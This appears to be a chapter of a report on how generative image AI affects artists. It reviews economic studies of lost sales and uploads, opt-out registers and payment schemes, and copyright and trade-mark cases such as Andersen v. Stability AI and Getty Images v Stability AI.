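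*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) makes this comparison on Pixiv, the largest site for anime and manga art. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an anime image generator based on Stable Diffusion to NovelAI, its subscription service for AI-assisted writing. The generator suited single illustrations better than comics, which need the same character to look consistent from panel to panel. By November, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators had used AI, so newcomers probably posted most of the AI pictures.

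After the launch, uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI fell 10.1% relative to those by comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to commercial pages such as paid subscriptions. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and artists sell subscriptions to the viewers they attract. Both uploads and bookmarks fell more for illustrators who drew characters from franchises that AI users favoured, such as Pokémon. Some of the most exposed illustrators responded by drawing from more franchises.

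These results measure posts and attention, not income. They also can't separate the effect of the paid service from that of open weights, because hackers leaked NovelAI's model three days after the launch and people could then run it at home. Lin found a larger fall on the art site DeviantArt, where digital artists who didn't use AI published 21% less relative to makers of crafts such as jewellery. Kim and colleagues suggest that studies of popular, productive artists overstate the average effect, since the fall on Pixiv was largest among the most productive 1%.

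*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the NovelAI leak to study prices on a large Chinese site where customers commission pictures. It compares anime character art with wallpaper, which the leaked model couldn't make, and reports that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

The reported changes in prices, orders and revenue can't all be ordinary percentages. With prices at 36% of their old level and orders at 221%, revenue would have fallen by about 20%. The figures are consistent if read as changes in logarithms, a common scale in economics. On that reading, prices fell by about 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 75%. Artists would have earned more in total but roughly half as much per order, so they would have benefited only if AI also halved the time each order took. Artists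 registered before the leak won 97% of the later orders. Most of the growth came from cheap personal commissions, while commercial orders hardly changed. The comparison covers only two kinds of picture.

Stock images provide the clearest evidence on sales. In December 2022, a large marketplace began to accept AI pictures if their makers labelled them, but kept them out of certain markets, such as pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used those markets for comparison. They now estimate, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), that total sales rose by 82% while sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28%. The number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by 29%. Since the marketplace sets one price for all pictures, earnings from pictures made without AI probably fell by about as much as their sales.

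The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. A year earlier, Goldberg and Lam had estimated that total sales rose by 39% and the number of artists fell by 23%. Artists who moved into the protected markets could also have made the contrast look larger than it was.

Research on freelance work is less consistent. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), one study of the freelance site Upwork found no fall in demand for image work, while another found fewer jobs and lower pay in design, image editing and art. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 17% fall in job posts for image creation. For American artists as a whole, Christos Makridis found no clear short-run collapse in earnings, according to the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*. But Makridis ranked occupations by their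 exposure to language models, so the result may be weak evidence about illustrators.

### The cost of being imitated

All of these studies measure competition from AI pictures in general. A magazine that generates a woman at a petrol pump instead of buying a photograph isn't imitating anyone. Marren could lose half her commissions this way even if no user typed her name, and thousands of people could imitate her without her losing a client. Researchers could test whether imitation itself reduces income by following artists whose names were common in prompts and comparing their incomes with those of similar artists whose names were rare.

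The closest evidence is about what buyers will pay. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, found artists' names in 45.7% of 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts. They then asked 200 people to choose between T-shirts priced from about $10 to $20, printed with Midjourney images made with or without an artist's name in the prompt. Alphonse Mucha's style added $7.52 to what the average person would pay and Ansel Adams's added $3.44. Frida Kahlo's lowered it by $2.71, though that drop could easily be chance. In a second experiment, with 168 people and wall art, an artist's style added $4.67 on average.

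So a style can be worth money to whoever sells the picture. But the T-shirt test compared prompts that named an artist with prompts that named no style, and "Art Nouveau poster" might have added as much value as "Mucha". The participants weren't spending their own money, and three of the four artists on the T-shirts were long dead. A buyer's willingness to pay extra also doesn't measure what the artist loses.

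### Asking first, or letting artists object

Under an opt-in system, a developer uses only pictures whose owners have agreed. CommonCanvas was trained on openly licensed pictures and Adobe's Firefly on licensed ones, which shows that this is practical. Most proposals and registers have instead used an opt-out, which leaves artists to do the work of keeping their pictures out.

The best-known opt-out register belongs to Spawning, which the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst founded in 2022. LAION's datasets contain links to pictures, not the pictures themselves, so each developer has to download the images. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that the downloading program goes through the links one by one, so it can check each against a register and skip those whose owners object.

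In December 2022 Stability AI promised to honor artists' opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. By the March 2023 deadline, the opt-out register held about 80 million works, equal to only about 3% of the more than two billion LAION images used for Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

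Individual artists registered very few of the 80 million artworks covered by opt-out requests. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) puts the number at just over 40,000, or 0.05%, which would be about 2,000 artists if each registered 20 works. Platforms and large rights holders such as ArtStation and Shutterstock registered the rest. It is unclear whether Stability AI kept its promise.

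European Union law gives opt-outs some legal force. Rights holders can reserve their works from text and data mining, though not from mining by academic researchers, if they do so in a form that software can read. Agreeing on the form has been difficult. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten independent methods, including files that cover a whole website and labels inside an image file, and they sometimes conflict. Common Crawl found one of these signals, a header called tdm-reservation, only 115 times in a sample of 19.7 million records from its 2023 crawl. Other signals were probably more common, and use may have grown since.

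Developers also differ considerably in how their AI crawlers treat robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may visit, according to the report of a 2024 workshop on the subject published by the RFC Editor. Many users of Common Crawl's data didn't know about the legal opt-out requests it had received, so it published a list of them (Common Crawl, 2025). London Freelance Branch's *Lords demand respect for copyright* reports that a House of Lords committee called opt-outs "not a viable foundation" and the existing tools an unreasonable burden on individual creators.

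Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for all the methods, so that "no training" would mean the same thing everywhere. This would make Marren's wishes clearer, but a file on her website still wouldn't cover the copies of her ferry picture on Pinterest.

An opt-out cannot change a model whose weights are already public. Developers can only use it to decide what to leave out of future training, and Spawning's deadline came more than six months after the release of Stable Diffusion 1, which can no longer be withdrawn. People can also use an artist's work after the original training. John Collomosse, a professor who gave evidence to the UK Parliament, said rights holders face the same problem of control during training, later fine-tuning and sometimes while a model is running. A company could check an opt-out register at each stage, but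 someone training a LoRA at home has no reason to.

### Ways of paying artists

Artists could be paid a flat fee for training, a royalty each time someone uses their style, or a share of a fund that divides part of a company's income among contributors. In the wall-art experiment, Wang, Bell and colleagues told participants how the seller would treat the artist. People valued a picture more if the artist received a royalty, but a flat fee made no clear difference. They also preferred pictures that used no named artist's style to pictures that used the style of an artist who got nothing, and 87% agreed that artists should be fairly compensated when AI uses their style.

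Artists have mixed views on payment. When Lovato and colleagues asked them what would be fair in exchange for training on their work, 37% chose some kind of fee or share of profits. Only 1% chose a tax on those who profit from AI art, the closest option to a public levy. Lovato and colleagues summarise another 51% as not needing payment but caring about who profits. That summary is too broad, because the 51% includes 18% who would donate their work and 5% who simply didn't need to profit. About 29% chose answers that objected to others profiting, mainly companies.

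Goldberg and Lam think the decline in work made without AI may justify some compensation for the owners of training pictures, though they haven't calculated whether society would gain overall. A flat fee or fund is easy to run but would pay most artists very little. Royalties could pay more to the artists people imitate, but someone must record the use and collect the money. A hosted service could do both, but nobody can do either when people run a model at home. Any money for that use would have to come from elsewhere, such as the fees some developers charge businesses for using their weights.

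## What copyright law says about style, training and outputs

Copyright protects an artist's expression, meaning the particular form she gives a picture, but not the ideas behind it. Courts usually add that it doesn't protect style either. Ilse Marren can stop someone from selling copies of her ferry painting, but other painters are free to paint harbours at dusk with a palette knife.

The rule can be hard to apply because a picture's style and its expression both consist largely of choices about colour, line and composition.

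### Steinberg's view of the world

A federal court in New York had to distinguish style from protected expression in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg's 1976 cover for The New Yorker looks west from Ninth Avenue, showing a few Manhattan blocks in detail and the rest of the world shrunk to almost nothing beyond the Hudson. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* looks east across a few detailed blocks to a tiny Europe, with Moscow at the far end. Its creators admitted using Steinberg's drawing as a reference.

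Judge Louis Stanton agreed that nobody could own the idea of a self-centred New Yorker's map of the world, but found infringement without a trial. Both pictures showed a view straight down a wide street that crossed two avenues before reaching the water. Both had a thin band of blue wash for the sky, a red line at the horizon and similar spiky lettering. Stanton also counted the shared sketchy, whimsical style against Columbia, because style is "one ingredient of 'expression'".

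The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues in *Elements of Style* (2024) that the usual slogan about style is therefore too simple, since courts give weight to stylistic similarities when they compare pictures. But Columbia's poster shared much more with Steinberg's drawing than its style. A generated harbour with a stranded ferry, seen from the same spot with the same high horizon, might give Marren a case like Steinberg's. The picture of the tram in the snow shares only her knife marks, horizon and shadows, so she would probably lose a case over it.

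The EU's top court set a stricter test in December 2025, in two disputes over furniture designs. It held that a court should ask whether the later object recognisably reproduces the earlier one's creative elements, and that a similar overall impression is not enough. If courts apply this test to paintings, Marren would have to identify particular choices of hers in the generated picture.

In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended that Congress not protect artists' styles from AI imitation. It took artists' worries seriously but thought artists already had some remedies, such as copyright when an output copies protected elements and unfair-competition law when a seller misuses an artist's name. It also left open the possibility that copying an artist's works to train a model to imitate her could support a copyright claim.

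### Copying pictures to train a model

To train on the pictures in LAION's datasets, a developer first has to download copies of them, which requires permission unless an exception applies. In the United States the relevant exception is fair use. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists its four factors as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

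If Marren sued over training, two of these would tend to favour her, because her paintings are creative works and the developer copied the whole of each one. The developer would answer that it used them for a very different purpose, to learn general patterns from which a model can make new pictures. The outcome would then probably depend on how this use affected the market for her paintings.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models in June 2025, and they disagreed about whether competition from a model's output is a harm under copyright law. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He thought competition from machine-written books was no more a copyright harm than competition from schoolchildren who had been taught to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because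 the authors suing it had brought so little evidence of lost sales. He called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt and wrote that a flood of competing works could often defeat a fair use defence.

The Copyright Office had taken a position close to Chhabria's a month earlier, in a pre-publication version of its report on training. It warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind, and that outputs in a similar style could add to this harm. Courts don't have to follow the Office, but its theory would give style some legal importance without protecting it directly. If users generated thousands of harbour scenes in Marren's style, none of which infringed her copyright, her lost sales could still count against the developer when a court decides whether copying her paintings was fair use.

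Developers reasonably object that if anyone may sell a picture of a harbour in Marren's style, it seems odd to count that lawful competition as a harm under copyright. The best reply is that fair use is an exception to the owner's rights, and a developer relying on it should have to account for the effects of the copying.

Proof would be difficult either way. Goldberg and Lam measured a fall in sales of stock pictures made without AI, which is the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing. But a generator trained only on licensed pictures might have caused much of the same loss.

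A person who trains a LoRA on one artist would have a weaker defence than the developer of a general model. The whole purpose of Ogbogu Kalu's model was to produce pictures like Hollie Mengert's, and she would bear most of any lost sales. None of the lawsuits described below involves such a model.

#### Europe and Japan

European Union law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access, and everyone else may do so unless the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data, even if they publish the models' weights.

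In the leading German case on image datasets, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its caption. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that the research exception covered this, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. The agency's terms had banned automated downloading, but the appeal judges did not accept the ban as a valid opt-out because software at the time could not have read it reliably. The rulings cover the making of a dataset. A company that downloads the same pictures to train a commercial model would have to rely on the general exception, which applies only if the rights holder has not opted out.

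Japan's exception is broader. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis when the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in the works, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. In its 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs concluded that the exception covers training that leads only to a similar style, but not training a model on a small set of works in order to reproduce their creative expression. Whether a Marren LoRA is lawful in Japan may therefore depend on whether her harbours share creative expression or only a style, a distinction that was also at issue in Steinberg.

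Britain has a mining exception only for non-commercial research, so it often matters there where the training took place.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed a proposed class action in San Francisco against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed everything except Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her works for training. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their works with the Copyright Office, which American artists must do before suing. Orrick also wanted the artists to explain more clearly their allegation that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of the training pictures.

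The artists filed a new complaint that added seven plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and named Runway as a defendant. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed copyright claims against all four companies to continue. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore did not decide whether any of the companies infringed copyright or whether training is unlawful.

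The artists accuse Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney of copying their works for training. They also accuse Stability AI and Runway of inducing others to infringe by giving Stable Diffusion away. DeviantArt trained no model and only built Stable Diffusion 1.4 into its own generator, DreamUp. It argued that if this made it liable, the millions of people who had downloaded the model would be liable too. Orrick deferred that question because the answer depends on how the model works and what it contains.

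The inducement claim matters most for open weights. A company isn't normally liable for customers' infringements just for selling a product that can be used unlawfully, which is why the makers of video recorders won in the Supreme Court in 1984. Stability AI made the same argument, since people can use Stable Diffusion without naming any artist. Orrick distinguished the 1984 case because the artists allege that Stable Diffusion, unlike the recorders, was built largely on copyrighted works and draws on them whenever it runs.

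The artists also quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who had described compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The file is far too small for this to be literally true, but the statement may still help the artists as evidence of what he wanted people to believe the model could do. Stability AI calls the reproduction of training pictures a glitch, while the artists say it is part of the design.

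Orrick permanently dismissed the claims that the companies had removed copyright information, such as signatures and captions, because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. He also dismissed a claim that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves. The artists argued that this claim was about imitating their style and profiting from their reputations, but their complaint had based it on the use of their works, which federal copyright law already covers. He gave them one more chance to rewrite the claim.

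The case has moved slowly since. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), it is proceeding on the copyright claims against all four companies and on claims against Midjourney over the use of artists' names. In September 2026 Orrick postponed the main hearing to 29 September 2027, when he will consider whether the artists can represent a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, but he wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

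Rutkowski may gain less than expected from the copyright part of the case, because the 2024 ruling does not list him among the six artists with registered works in the main claims over LAION's largest dataset. However, he is one of the five artists suing Midjourney over the use of their names.

### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

If a model's weights contain copies of artworks, everyone who downloads or shares the file makes more copies. If the weights don't contain copies, the developer may still have infringed copyright during training, but people who use the finished file copy Marren's work only when it generates an image too close to one of her pictures. Whether weights contain copies therefore matters much more for Stable Diffusion, which people can download, than for a hosted service such as Midjourney.

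Judge Orrick accepted that the model could contain a work in the form of numbers, much as a videodisc contains a film, and he noted research in which the model had reproduced training images. He did not decide whether the model contains the artists' own works, which is a matter for evidence.

#### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the company had trained on millions of Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped most of its case. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them.

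The remaining copyright claim was about importing the model. British law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because making its weights would have been unlawful if Stability AI had done so in Britain. Getty did not contend that the model stored its photographs, but argued that storage was not required.

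Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a file, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her as writing that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

The judgment is narrower than headlines about an AI victory might suggest. Smith took it as agreed that the model stored none of Getty's photographs, so she did not have to weigh evidence that it had memorised some of them. She also did not decide whether training in Britain would be lawful. In a shorter High Court ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she formally dismissed the abandoned claims but insisted that the order record how Getty had given them up, so that no one could later suggest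 the court had ruled on them.

She also let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expects the appeal to address whether an infringing copy must be an actual copy and whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion was not one. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. Getty is also suing Stability AI in California, where it can still argue about training.

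A win for Getty could discourage open release of model weights but give British artists little protection from imitation. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter Britain only when somebody downloads them. The web version would presumably not infringe, because its users send prompts to servers abroad. A company could then avoid infringing by keeping its weights on foreign servers, even if it had trained on the same pictures.

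#### The Munich ruling

One week after Smith's judgment, a court in Munich reached a different result in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's chatbot could repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights, that this was a form of copying, and that the exception for data mining did not cover it.

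The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because their facts differed. In the Munich case the model could reproduce the lyrics, while in Smith's case the parties agreed that the model did not contain the photographs. The Copyright Office's 2025 report suggests a rule that fits both cases, under which weights can be a copy of a work if the model has retained a substantial amount of its protected expression.

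On that view, Stable Diffusion could be a copy of only the few training pictures it can reproduce. That would help the owner of a photograph duplicated many times in the training data, but it would do little for Marren if the model had learned only how her harbours generally look.

### When a generated picture infringes

American courts compare a generated picture with an artist's work by asking whether the two are substantially similar in their protected expression. A user can infringe without intending to copy. The similarity requirement was a problem for the original Andersen complaint because the artists conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture.

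Characters are easier to protect than styles. American courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character in its own right, whatever scene it appears in. An image of the fox in the yellow raincoat could therefore infringe Marren's copyright even if it were a glossy 3D rendering that looked nothing like her paintings. An image of a tram that matched her style exactly probably would not infringe.

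#### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Between them they own characters including Darth Vader, Yoda, Bart Simpson, Superman and Bugs Bunny. They allege that Midjourney infringed their copyrights both by training on pictures of these characters and by letting users generate new pictures of them. According to Warner's complaint, even a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle", which names no character, produced some of the studio's superheroes.

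Midjourney's main defence is fair use, and it also wants the studios to disclose how they use AI themselves. Grant reports that the court refused to order this disclosure in June 2026 and that Midjourney asked for a review. The company argues that if the studios train on other people's works, this would be "powerful evidence" that their industry regards the practice as fair. The studios' lawyer had earlier called the company's requests a fishing expedition.

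Midjourney's argument has some force, because courts can consider what is customary in an industry. But a common practice can still be unlawful, and it would matter a great deal whether the studios had used scraped pictures or ones they owned or licensed. The argument also seems better suited to training than to outputs. Even if every Hollywood studio trained on scraped pictures, that wouldn't justify Midjourney supplying its subscribers with pictures of Yoda.

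A win for the studios might do little for artists whose complaint is about style. A court could rule against Midjourney because its outputs contained recognisable characters, without changing the legal status of the tram. A broad ruling on training would matter much more, since Marren's pictures went through the same training process as Disney's.

#### EVOX and the photographic "look"

A newer case is more relevant to the question of style. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars for commercial use, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in California in July 2026. It alleges that LAION's datasets included about 104,000 of its photographs and that developers used them to train Stable Diffusion.

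In October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss EVOX's claims. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises their arguments. Stability AI argues that EVOX is using its claim about outputs to protect a "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also argues that training was fair use and that users, not the company, make the outputs. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

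The argument about the look is probably strong. Many photographers put cars on a white background at about the same height because buyers want to see the cars clearly, and a court is unlikely to let one company own that arrangement. The look is also much less personal than Marren's style. But winning on this point wouldn't answer the claim about training, because the alleged copying of 104,000 photographs doesn't depend on what any output looks like.

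Stability AI also argues that EVOX sued too late. American law gives copyright owners three years to sue, and Stable Diffusion and the datasets were public by October 2022. If the court agrees, it may also be too late for many artists who have not yet sued over the training of the first versions, though that may depend on when each of them could reasonably have discovered the copying.

Stability AI also relies on *Cox v. Sony*, a more recent Supreme Court decision about when one business is responsible for infringement by others. The company reads the decision as requiring intent, which could affect *Andersen*. Orrick allowed the inducement claims in that case in 2024 partly because he could infer that Stability AI had designed the model to facilitate infringement. The artists may now need firmer evidence of what the company intended.

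#### Who made the picture

When someone uses a hosted service, the company's computers make the picture, so the company has difficulty arguing that it was uninvolved. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its chatbot produced. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That case concerns news articles, and the court does not have to follow its advisers.

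When a user runs downloaded weights, the user's computer makes the picture, so an artist might have to sue the user. Getty's claim about outputs ended after Stability AI blocked the offending prompts on its own service, which Getty accepted gave it most of what it could have won, but someone running an old version at home can still use those prompts.

### Artists' names and Getty's watermark

Trade mark and unfair-competition law protect buyers from being misled about who made or approved a product. They could therefore cover the misuse of an artist's name without giving her a right in her style.

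Five artists, including Andersen and Rutkowski, make such claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark law. They allege that David Holz, the company's founder, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord and promoted it as a guide to styles Midjourney could produce. They also allege that the company displayed pictures made with some of their names in its online showcase. They argue that customers could conclude the artists had endorsed the product.

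Midjourney replied that the list did not imply endorsement, and that Holz had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Orrick would not consider that explanation so early in the case and let the claim continue. The showcase may be the artists' better evidence. A polished picture on a company's own website with an artist's name attached could mislead more people than a list of 4,700 names, which most would probably take for a catalogue rather than a set of endorsements.

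The second claim is about trade dress, the overall appearance by which buyers recognise a product's source. This claim comes closest to claiming a style directly. The artists describe Rutkowski's trade dress as lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, and Julia Kaye's as three-panel black-and-white comics in thin ink lines. They allege that CLIP works as a "trade dress database" from which Midjourney can retrieve each artist's look.

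Orrick wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" as such. He acknowledged that courts have almost always refused to treat an artist's style as a trade mark, but he let the claim proceed because the earlier cases involved nothing like CLIP together with a published list of names.

The trade dress claim is probably the weakest of the surviving claims. CLIP doesn't store a set of looks, and the denoiser produces the image. The description of Rutkowski's style would also fit many other fantasy painters. The description of Kaye's is more specific, but it covers a format that other cartoonists may want to use.

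Getty's only success in London was on trade marks. Some versions of Stable Diffusion added Getty's watermarks to new pictures because so many of the training photographs carried them. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* describes one example, a picture of a Japanese garden from version 2.1 with a blurred Getty mark. Smith found that this infringed the trade mark, but she rejected a broader claim that such pictures had damaged Getty's reputation. There was no real evidence of harm, and nobody could say how many of these pictures existed. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the findings of infringement cover only versions 1 and 2.

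An artist such as Marren could try a similar argument if a model put her signature on a picture she hadn't made. She would first have to show that buyers recognise the signature as a sign of her work, which would be easier for an established illustrator than for a beginner. Like Getty, she would also have difficulty showing how often the model added her signature.

Smith refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. She also declined to add a formal warning of punishment to her order, partly because the company had retired all the versions concerned. Copies that people had already downloaded can still produce the watermark.
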